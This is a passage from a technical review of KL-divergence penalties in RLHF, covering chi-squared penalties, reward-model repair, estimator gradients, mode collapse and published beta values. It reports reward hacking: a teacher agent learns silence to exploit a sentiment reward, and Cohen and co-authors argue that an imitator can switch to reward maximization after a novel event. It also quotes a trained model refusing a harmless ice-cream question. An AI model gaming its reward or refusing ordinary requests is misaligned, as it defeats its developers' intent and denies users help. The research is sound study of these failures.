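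A small KL divergence allows the catastrophic case, but there is no evidence that it has happened in ordinary RLHF. The search for it was far from exhaustive, however, and covered only two reward models. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward rules out the problem. This is an easy precaution when the reward is only a proxy, but it can distort a reward that is meant to have extreme values, such as trading profits.

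### The case for chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for replacing KL with a divergence that penalizes rare responses more heavily, and so do Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Both propose the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

The chi-squared divergence is the policy's average of the ratio π/π_ref, minus 1, whereas KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. If a policy always uses a trick that appears in 1 of every 20 reference responses, the KL divergence is about 3 and the chi-squared divergence is 19. If the trick appears in only 1 of every 22,000 reference responses, KL rises only to about 10, while chi-squared rises to about 22,000.

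The main argument for chi-squared is that it fits what developers know about their reward model. Training makes the error small on average over reference responses, but it doesn't limit the largest error anywhere, which is the quantity M in the Pinsker bound. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that uses only the average:

|E_π[e] − E_ref[e]| ≤ s · √χ²(π‖π_ref)

where s is the standard deviation of the error over reference responses. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for differences between pairs of responses, which are all that comparison data can reveal.

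KL has no equivalent guarantee. Suppose a reward model is exact except on one response, which the reference policy produces once in a million samples and the model overrates by 1,000 points. The model's average squared error under the reference policy is 1, which could look acceptable. A policy that gives that response a probability of 5% is only 0.5 nats from the reference, yet the average error under this policy is 50 points. The policy's chi-squared divergence is about 2,500, so the chi-squared bound is about 50 points, which matches the actual error.

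The chi-squared bound is also tighter in the three-response example, where the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 3. At β = 1, the average error rises by 1.11. The chi-squared bound is 1.13, and the Pinsker bound is 1.75.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the idea into a guarantee about true reward. Let c be the correlation between score and true reward over reference responses, and σ̂ and σ* their standard deviations. If c is positive, then

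gain in true reward / σ* ≥ (1/c) · [gain in score / σ̂ − √((1 − c²) · χ²)]

In the three-response example, the correlation c is 0.47. The Pinsker bound could not guarantee any improvement, but this bound guarantees a gain of 0.03 at β = 3, where the actual gain is 0.04. Maximizing the right-hand side of this bound also determines the penalty, which is the square root of the chi-squared divergence multiplied by σ̂·√(1 − c²). That coefficient is 0.87σ̂ when c is 0.5 and 0.44σ̂ when c is 0.9, so a better reward model needs a weaker penalty, as the first rationale predicts. A developer could estimate c by having people rate a sample of reference responses.

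The experiments favour chi-squared less clearly than the theory does. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF test, the best chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. The KL result varied by 0.27 between random seeds, so the difference is only weak evidence for chi-squared. The chi-squared results did vary less between seeds, and the penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients.

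Huang and colleagues tested the idea on direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues. Instead of training a separate reward model, DPO uses the formula for the tilted distribution to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then fits those probabilities to the comparisons. Huang and colleagues add the ratio π/π_ref to its logarithm in the DPO formula, which is equivalent to penalizing both divergences. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy then makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under π_ref. With KL alone the limit is exp(R/β), so when R/β = 10, the limit is about 22,000 instead of 11.

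They trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline. The table gives win rates.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | With chi-squared added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the methods perform about equally well. The modified version does much better when β is too small or training runs too long. Part of this improvement comes from a stronger penalty, since the new term is added to the old one, and the modified policies stayed closer to the reference at the same β. Huang and colleagues also construct a theoretical case in which no value of β makes DPO work well, but they call their experiments preliminary. All of these experiments use a fixed set of comparisons, without new samples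 from the policy.

Both papers make a good case that a chi-squared penalty is less sensitive to a badly chosen coefficient, but neither shows that it works much better than a well-tuned KL penalty in ordinary RLHF.

For agents that act over many steps, changing the divergence may not be enough. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing changes in the agent's choice at each step, with either divergence, failed to improve on the starting policy. Slightly smaller doses looked similar step by step but led to very different blood sugar levels. Penalizing changes in which states the agent reached solved most of the problem. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

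### When the reference only imitates the people one trusts

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Michael Cohen and three co-authors, asks whether the reference itself is safe to stay close to, since it only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. In the earlier example, the reference gave a one-in-a-thousand chance to an action that those people would never take. Pre-training minimizes the divergence of the people from the reference, which is only 0.001 nats in this case. But a policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people. Switching to chi-squared would not help, since any divergence between identical policies is zero.

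Cohen and his co-authors prove a stronger result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computer program that might describe the people it imitates, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that fits the data so far, another program behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever maximizes reward. If both the event and the reward are easy to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, say by Δ bits. The two fit the past equally well, so the imitator must give the second at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximizing reward while accumulating only about Δ bits of divergence over its whole lifetime. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

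In the same paper's experiment, an agent built on the Mixtral base model played a teacher, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The teacher's reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies, and an empty reply earned half the maximum. The researchers first tried a constant KL penalty but could not find a good coefficient. Either the agent found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They instead gave each agent a fixed total divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

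With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student usually did the same. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After that, silence was the most natural continuation of the conversation, so keeping it up added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model to be the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat ones. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, which would put the 10-nat agent more than 10 nats from human behaviour.

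Spreading the same total divergence over a longer conversation did not weaken the effect, and at 20 nats the share of empty replies increased. A low average divergence per token is therefore not reassuring when the conversation is long. The researchers recommend considering the total divergence instead.

The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and the experiment confirms only parts of the argument. The agent did exploit a simple behaviour, silence, that the base model had not ruled out. But in the theorem the behaviour is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence was simple for other reasons. A sentiment score for the student's replies is also a much cruder reward than a model trained on human comparisons. The practical lesson is narrower. A reference policy protects only against behaviour that it makes very improbable, and imitation alone does not ensure that unwanted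 behaviour is that improbable.

Cohen and his co-authors propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people being imitated assigns to it. An agent that stayed close to this reference would be guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people. The probabilities would often add up to less than 1, and the agent would ask for help the rest of the time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model.

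### Repairing the reward model

If the danger is that the reward model becomes inaccurate as the policy moves, developers could update the reward model instead of holding the policy back. Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to estimate what this is worth. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

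k · (d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)] = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the new comparisons add b·d·log k. They also move the peak k times further out in d, which is k² times in KL. These assumptions cannot hold for very large k, but the formula shows why no divergence from the original reference is too large in itself if fresh comparisons keep pace.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to get some of this benefit without new comparisons. After each stage of training, the method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. The weight of a pair is

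w = [π(y₁) · π(y₂)] / [π_ref(y₁) · π_ref(y₂)]

With enough data, this makes the old comparisons equivalent to a sample from the current policy. The method then measures the KL penalty from the current policy, on the grounds that the new reward model is most accurate there.

On Reddit summaries judged by a gold reward model, three stages raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 80.5% to 89.6%. Tuning the KL coefficient β improved PPO's gold reward, but PPO still fell short of the new method, both in its best result and in its gold reward at a given divergence. This tuning comparison used a single random seed.

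Two details weaken this evidence that repairing the reward model is better than restricting the policy. In a separate test, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%, but moving the reference while keeping the original reward model won 67.5%, so most of the improvement may come from the change to the KL penalty. The weights also had very little effect on how much each pair counted. Full weights vary so widely that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which means a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only about 1.4% more. Retraining may have helped for a reason other than the weighting, for example because the new reward model did not share all the errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

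*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2026 paper that called the penalty a last-resort hedge, changes how training uses the reward model but leaves the model itself as it is. The method assumes that the true rewards for each prompt could differ from the scores by some total amount δ. It then searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the gap between its reward and that of the best policy one could have chosen knowing the true rewards. The version the researchers implement amounts to a bonus for responses that have a high score but a low probability under the current policy.

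In their benchmark, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. More conventional robust optimization, which maximizes the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. These are the peaks of each run, so a developer would still need a way to know when to stop training.

The theory behind the method has no reference policy. For the three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 3 and δ = 10, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, whatever the reference policy. As δ grows, the solution approaches a uniform distribution, which would produce gibberish for real text. In practice, training starts from a good language model and considers only responses that the model samples, so closeness to the starting model still helps prevent gibberish. The method also uses KL divergence to decide how large δ should be as the policy drifts, so KL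 still serves as a rough guide to how far one can trust the reward model.

### Using KL as a guide

KL divergence is only a loose guide to the reward model's error. The error can be enormous at half a nat, while Stiennon and colleagues' policy still wrote good summaries at 14 nats. But KL is informative within a given setup. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward followed smooth curves and peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of different sizes. A developer who has found the peak once, by asking people to judge responses from several points in a run, can reasonably use it to decide where to end similar runs, but would have to find it again after changing the reward model or algorithm.

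The reward model's reliability therefore gives a developer a reason to choose a stopping point, which they can reach by tuning β, setting a target divergence, or stopping early. None of these methods replaces limiting extreme scores or collecting new comparisons when the policy has moved a long way.

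## Does training reach the Bayesian posterior?

Under the third rationale, a model trained with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian posterior, the tilted distribution. The algebra proves only that the posterior is the best policy under the penalized objective. If training stops far from that optimum, the posterior cannot explain how trained models behave.

### Comparing trained policies with the exact optimum

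Ziegler and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 on their sentiment task, using the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) and 24-token continuations. They used the classifier's log-odds directly as the reward, so they could estimate the posterior without any training. They sampled many continuations from the reference policy, weighted each by exp(r/β), and averaged the rewards. Repeating this for different values of β gave the highest reward that any policy could earn at each KL divergence.

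After 2 million continuations, the number Ziegler and colleagues used in their main experiments, the PPO policies still earned less than this optimum. The researchers call the gap "significant" but say it "largely closed" with more training.

One can convert a gap in reward into a distance from the posterior. If a trained policy π and the posterior q have the same divergence from the reference, then

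E_q[r] − E_π[r] = β · KL(π‖q)

A shortfall of 0.5 points at β = 0.1 would therefore put the policy 5 nats from the posterior. But a small shortfall doesn't show that the policy has kept the posterior's variety, because dropping a response entirely can add little to the shortfall, as with response B in the earlier example.

The comparison is also practical only at small divergences, because estimating a posterior that is d nats from the reference takes roughly e^d samples. That is about 3,000 samples at 8 nats but 66 million at 18 nats, the divergence that one of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization policies reached. Ziegler and colleagues' policies kept earning more reward at larger divergences, but estimating the optimum there would have taken too many samples.

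They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference, so they introduced a controller to adjust β. This finding is less favourable to the Bayesian view. Each β has only one posterior, with one divergence from the reference, so those runs cannot all have reached it.

### Getting the gradient of the penalty right

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training software estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled. Write u for the log-ratio log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] of a sampled response. Three estimators are common:

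k1 = u

k2 = u²/2

k3 = u + e^(−u) − 1

The average of k1 over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. The extra terms in k3 average to zero, so k3 has the same average as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less. For the three tokens ", he would" in Hugging Face's example, k1 is −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, and k3 is 0.06, 0.001 and 0.17. k2 is slightly biased but accurate when the two policies are close.

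Training also needs the gradient of the divergence, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a good estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. A change in the policy's parameters affects the divergence in two ways: it changes each response's log-ratio, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. For an unbiased estimate k, the full gradient is

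∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)]

Many programs add the KL estimate k to the training loss and differentiate it. The responses have already been sampled, so this gives only E[∇k].

For k1, that term is E[∇log π(y)], which is always zero because probabilities add up to 1. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore adds noise but has no regularizing effect on average, whatever the coefficient. For k2, the term is the correct gradient, even though k2 is the biased estimate. For k3, it is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. Most papers call this direction the forward KL and the usual penalty the reverse KL.

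Adding the estimate to the reward gives the other term, E[k · ∇log π(y)]. With k1, this term is the whole gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), so Ziegler and colleagues' modified reward optimizes the penalized objective. With k3, it equals the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) minus the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). The subtracted part pushes down the probability of responses that are common under the reference, although the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference.

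GRPO, as its designers published it, puts k3 in the loss. If each estimate covers a whole response, the best policy under that penalty is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For responses A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the two optima are:

| β | Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tilted distribution | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 |
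| 1 | Optimum with k3 in the loss | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.652 |
| 0.1 | Tilted distribution | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| 0.1 | Optimum with k3 in the loss | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.964 |

At β = 1, the k3 version favours C more strongly than the posterior does. At β = 0.1, it still writes A about 2% of the time, because the forward KL becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to a response the reference model can produce. A developer who uses k3 in the loss therefore can't interpret 1/β as the number of times each comparison counts.

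Tang and Munos confirmed this on an artificial problem with 100 possible responses. With k3 in the loss, training converged to the second kind of optimum. With the correct gradient, it approached the tilted distribution and came closer when each update used more samples.

They also found a separate error in losses that treat each token on its own. An early token affects which tokens follow, and so how far the rest of the response diverges from the reference, but these losses leave out that effect. Putting the penalty in the reward includes it, provided the algorithm credits each token with the penalties that come later.

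### What the errors cost in practice

These mistakes matter little when the policy stays near the reference, since the two directions of KL are then almost equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics with β = 0.001, and using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each divergence as the correct gradient. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

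Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, looked for effects on accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and varied the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 1. Each update used fresh samples from the current policy. They tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

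Putting k1 in the reward gave better results than putting k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gain in accuracy was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Training with k1 in the loss was unstable for some coefficients, as a term that adds only noise might cause. Training with k3 in the reward partly or completely collapsed at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias and noise in the gradient, and the subtracted forward KL would explain the direction of that bias.

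This is good evidence for using the correct gradient, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian view. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not distance from the posterior, and the same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two versions. Both versions also gave better results with lower values of β.

They also experimented with responses from out-of-date copies of the policy, a common way to speed up training. None of the four versions has the correct gradient in that setting. Even so, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty. The second rationale explains this more easily than the third, because the penalty helped by restraining the policy while its samples were out of date, and the policy did not have to reach any particular distribution.

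*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives another reason to prefer k1. Its method uses the penalty on later tokens to decide how much credit to give an earlier token. Because k3 is never negative, it can only count against a token, whereas k1 can distinguish helpful deviations from harmful ones.

### Collapse with the correct gradient

With a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for the rest, the posterior approaches a simple limit as β shrinks: the reference policy restricted to valid responses. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model and works out how β determines the share of valid responses. If the reference policy is valid with probability p, the tilted distribution is valid with probability

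p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β))

Reaching 90% validity requires a β of 0.23 if the reference policy's outputs are valid 10% of the time, and 0.46 if they are valid half the time. The same β therefore sets different target success rates for different prompts. Dymetman suggests choosing the success rate and deriving β from it.

Training cannot minimize KL(π‖filtered model) directly, because this divergence is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake. Developers can only approach the filtered model by reducing β, and Dymetman argues that this can push training elsewhere. For any two policies, the difference in the penalized objective is

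(difference in validity) − β · (difference in KL from the reference)

When β is small, even a slight advantage in validity outweighs everything else. In one of his examples with five possible outputs, one policy is 93% valid and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model. Another is 98% valid but puts most of its probability on one output, and its distance is 0.54. The second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

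This would be harmless if training could reach the filtered model, which scores higher still. Dymetman therefore built an example where it can't. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 are valid, and the base model writes a valid one 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. The calculation covers all 27 sequences, so it has no sampling error.

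At β = 0.2, 97% of the trained policy's probability was on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.01, 99.6% was on 000. Almost all of that policy's output was valid, but its entropy was 0.04 nats, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model. Its total variation distance from the filtered model was 0.67, although the best bigram policy Dymetman found was 0.37 away.

The objective explains only part of this collapse. A bigram policy that never makes a mistake can use each middle token with only one first token, so the limits of the model reduce the nine valid sequences to at most three. The further narrowing to one is a failure of optimization. A policy that writes 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions is as valid as one that always writes 000 and is closer to the base model, so it scores higher at any β above zero. Its distance from the filtered model is about 0.49. At β = 0.01 its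 advantage is only about 0.004 points, which gave the optimizer a weak signal toward it.

Dymetman also tried a model that could remember the first token and represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the base model still collapsed when β was small, because early training toward validity concentrated the policy before it could approach the target. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The result therefore depended on the starting point, which it would not have done if training reliably reached the posterior.

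The example shows that a correct reward, a KL penalty and an exact gradient don't guarantee that training reaches the posterior. It doesn't show how much of the collapse in large language models has the same cause, because they can represent far more than a bigram model can.

### Whether the posterior is itself too narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the target distribution. When β is small, a tiny difference in reward greatly changes the odds between two responses. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the optimum makes that response about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Perfect training would produce almost no variety, even among responses that are nearly as good.

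If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy at every β. For example, if the reference policy generates one correct solution one-fifteenth as often as another, the ratio remains one-fifteenth. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every high-reward response to have high probability.

A defender of the Bayesian view needs a different answer to each case. The first is an objection to very small coefficients. With a calibrated Bradley–Terry reward and β = 1, a reward lead of 0.1 changes the odds by only 11%, whereas setting β = 0.001 amounts to counting each comparison a thousand times. The second is what Bayes' rule requires, because evidence that supports two answers equally should not change their relative odds. Developers who want all correct answers to be equally likely are rejecting the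 prior's odds, and training is not at fault for preserving them.

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments also shows more collapse than their theory predicts. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for answering either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run ended with a single answer, usually "1", which the base model favoured. The target can explain a strong preference for "1" if the base model already had one. But the runs that settled on "2" must have missed the target, because whatever the value of β, it favours whichever of two equally rewarded answers the base model favoured.

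Their remedy changes the target by raising the rewards of rare responses that score above a threshold, so that the optimum gives all such responses the same probability. In the number task, many runs learned to write "1" and "2" about equally often. On creative prompts for a chat model, one version scored 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, and produced more distinct kinds of answer.

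This weakens the prior's protection. Ziegler and colleagues' run without a penalty produced high-scoring gibberish. If similar gibberish passes the threshold, the new target makes it as likely as good text. Training may never produce it, but the objective no longer discourages it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL term "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. That claim about the KL term is too strong when rewards are exactly equal, because the optimal probability ratios between outcomes then don't depend on β. It better describes training in practice, where policies can collapse before a weak penalty has much effect.

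### Keeping the target and changing the method

Defenders can reply that most of these are failures of inference, which Korbak and colleagues separate from the choice of target. The reply is sound as advice on training models, but it gives less support to the claim that existing RLHF models behave as they do because they are posteriors. That claim requires the inference to have succeeded.

The obvious alternative is to minimize the forward KL from the target to the policy, KL(q‖π), as generative distributional control does. This differs from putting k3 in the loss. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward with a forward-KL penalty toward the reference is not generally equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from any fixed target.

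*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) studies distributional policy gradients, a family of algorithms that minimize the forward KL divergence from the target distribution to the policy. They replace the reward with P(y)/π(y), where P(y) is the unnormalized target probability. For the usual posterior, P(y) is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). A response that the policy produces too rarely gets a large weight, which falls as the response becomes more common. The remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* has a similar effect because it divides each reward by the outcome's current probability.

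However, a few rare responses with very large weights can dominate an update. Subtracting the average weight makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. That average, Z, stays the same as the policy changes, so developers can estimate it from samples collected throughout training. In tests on topic, sentiment and gender balance, subtracting it improved both stability and how well the models met their targets.

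When answers can be checked, a simpler method is to sample from the reference policy, discard the wrong answers and fine-tune on the rest. This minimizes the forward KL from the filtered model. It is practical if the reference policy is right one time in ten, but not if it is right one time in a million.

Dymetman cites two experimental papers that support moving toward the forward KL. Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) found that this gave more varied solutions, with a trade-off between variety and precision. Li and colleagues (2025) found that using the forward KL or a mixture of the two directions improved accuracy both with one attempt and with many. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared the two directions as penalties toward the reference, on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the model's answers more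 random than was useful. However, this comparison doesn't test forward-KL matching to the posterior.

The choice of divergence matters most when the model can't represent the target. In Dymetman's bigram example, the policy that minimized the forward KL from the filtered model produced valid outputs only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's 35%. A developer who needs correct answers might well prefer the collapsed policy, whose outputs were almost always valid. Both policies are attempts to approximate the same posterior, so a developer also has to decide which kind of error matters more.

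## How the coefficient is set when the reward is a learned model

The three rationales share one formula but give different advice about β. For training against a learned reward model, they imply the following.

| | Keeping the reward model reliable | Limiting each update | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What β depends on | The size of the reward model's errors | How far each update moves the policy and how stale its samples are | The scale and calibration of the reward (β = 1 if each comparison counts once) |
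| Whether β may change during training | Yes, if the reward model's reliable range changes | Yes, whenever updates become more or less reliable | Only if the evidence changes |
| Which policy the penalty measures from | One near the centre of the responses people compared | The sampling policy | The prior, until there is new evidence |
| When to stop | When true reward peaks | When reward stops rising | When training has converged |

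Published recipes are only a partial test of these predictions, because most developers report a value of β and perhaps a few alternatives they tried, and seldom vary one thing at a time.

### From a target divergence to a fixed coefficient

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 starts from a target divergence and adjusts β until the policy settles there. At each step it computes

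e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e. Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in some of their sentiment runs, and β is 0.15. If the policy has drifted to 12 nats, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.153. If the policy is at 7 nats, the error is −0.125 and β falls to 0.148. Since β can change by at most 2% per step, doubling it takes at least 35 steps, whereas the adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper could double in one.

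Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller to make runs with different random seeds comparable, which is an experimental convenience and not one of the three rationales. Still, a target divergence fits the reliability rationale best, because that rationale concerns how far the policy has moved. The controller adjusts β to hold the divergence near a chosen value, whereas a fixed β lets it vary. At the policy with the highest expected score for a given divergence, β equals the marginal gain in expected score per additional nat.

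Most developers later stopped using the adaptive controller. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared its code with several other open implementations of PPO for language models and found an adaptive controller in only one. Lambert writes that practice "swung back to a small static β", or to none when a program can check the answers. The widely used training library TRL once included Ziegler and colleagues' controller, but its developers have since removed it. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, used a constant coefficient of 0.05 as of 2026.

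### Coefficients from 2022 and 2023

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with β = 0.02. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports a sweep in which labelers rated responses from models trained with different coefficients. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Removing the penalty lowered ratings even though these runs mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, which also helps keep the model near its earlier behaviour. The sweep doesn't show whether errors in the reward model or unstable updates caused the poor ratings at β = 0, or whether stopping that run sooner would have helped.

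OpenAI's use of human ratings to choose the value fits the reliability rationale better than the Bayesian one. Under the reliability rationale, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, because the score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. The Bayesian rationale gives human ratings no role in setting β.

OpenAI also tried using the penalty to reverse declines that RLHF had caused on some public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it measured the penalty from the pretrained GPT-3 model instead of the supervised one and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The reward dropped a great deal, and the declines on these tests remained. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training largely reversed them. A likely reason the penalty didn't is that training measures the divergence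 only on its own prompts, so a small divergence there doesn't guarantee unchanged answers to other kinds of prompts.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 in the same year. Their policies' KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, people prefer it 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. This small difference explains why Bai's team suspected the penalty was unnecessary.

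This recipe is also the hardest to reconcile with the Bayesian rationale, because Bai and colleagues had checked their reward models' calibration. On held-out comparisons, models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Slight underconfidence would justify a β a little below 1, but not one a thousand times smaller. They also found that calibration worsened at high scores, which is a reason to use a larger coefficient under either rationale.

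Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023) used β = 0.01 for the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Meta said the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, which are the first two rationales. It trained each model for 200 to 400 iterations and used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the penalty was only one of two limits on how far the policy moved. Meta also scored its models with a second, more general reward model to check whether the main one was drifting away from human preferences. It saw no drift and thought this might be due to repeated rounds of new comparisons.

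The smaller coefficient for larger policies is harder to explain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model, true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policy sizes. If that holds for Llama 2, the reward model's reliability is no reason to use a weaker KL penalty for a 70-billion-parameter policy than for a small one trained on the same reward.

The Chinese company Baichuan lowered the coefficient while training its Baichuan 2 chat models, also from 2023. β started at 0.2 and decayed to 0.005 over 350 iterations. This forty-fold reduction makes sense if the early updates are the least reliable. Baichuan also guarded against unreliable early updates by training the network that estimates future rewards for 20 steps before updating the policy. The schedule is also compatible with the reliability rationale, because the comparison data included responses from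 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. It has no Bayesian justification, because the same comparisons count forty times as much at the end as at the start without any new evidence.

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports lower rewards with a weak KL penalty than with a moderate one. They trained models based on LLaMA-7B using PPO, with coefficients from 0 to 0.4. The average score was −2.86 without a penalty and −2.77 at β = 0.1. It peaked at −1.85 at β = 0.2 and was −2.13 at β = 0.4. If training had reached the optimum of the penalized objective, the score could only have risen as β fell. Mukobi and colleagues blame unstable training. The scores came from a second reward model trained on the other half of the data, but it agreed closely with the one used in training, so overoptimization is an unlikely explanation.

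This is the best evidence among these recipes that a penalty toward a fixed reference can crudely limit updates. It may not apply to better-tuned systems, because Mukobi and colleagues had struggled for months to get PPO to work. In their hyperparameter searches, 37% of the PPO runs diverged.

Their own method, SuperHF, shows what a penalty does once training is stable. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt and learns to imitate the one the reward model scores highest, with a KL penalty added to the loss. Without the penalty, the model reached the highest scores but gave nearly the same reply to every prompt. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it answered that the conversation "violates our community standards". With a coefficient of 0.35, the score was slightly lower and the replies stayed almost as varied as the original model's. When training started from a model that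 already followed instructions, a wider range of coefficients gave both high scores and varied replies.

### Why the values are not directly comparable

The coefficients so far run from 0.001 to 0.2, but some of that range comes from differences in bookkeeping.

The effect of β depends on how widely the scores spread. Meta whitened its scores, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, while Ivison and colleagues left theirs unchanged. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, a β of 0.01 after whitening restrains the policy as much as 0.025 would before it. When code whitens each batch separately, this conversion changes during training. The scores may bunch together as the policy improves, in which case whitening magnifies the differences that remain and the same β restrains the policy less. Some other implementations whiten the token rewards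 after subtracting the penalty, which rescales the score and the penalty together and preserves the balance between them.

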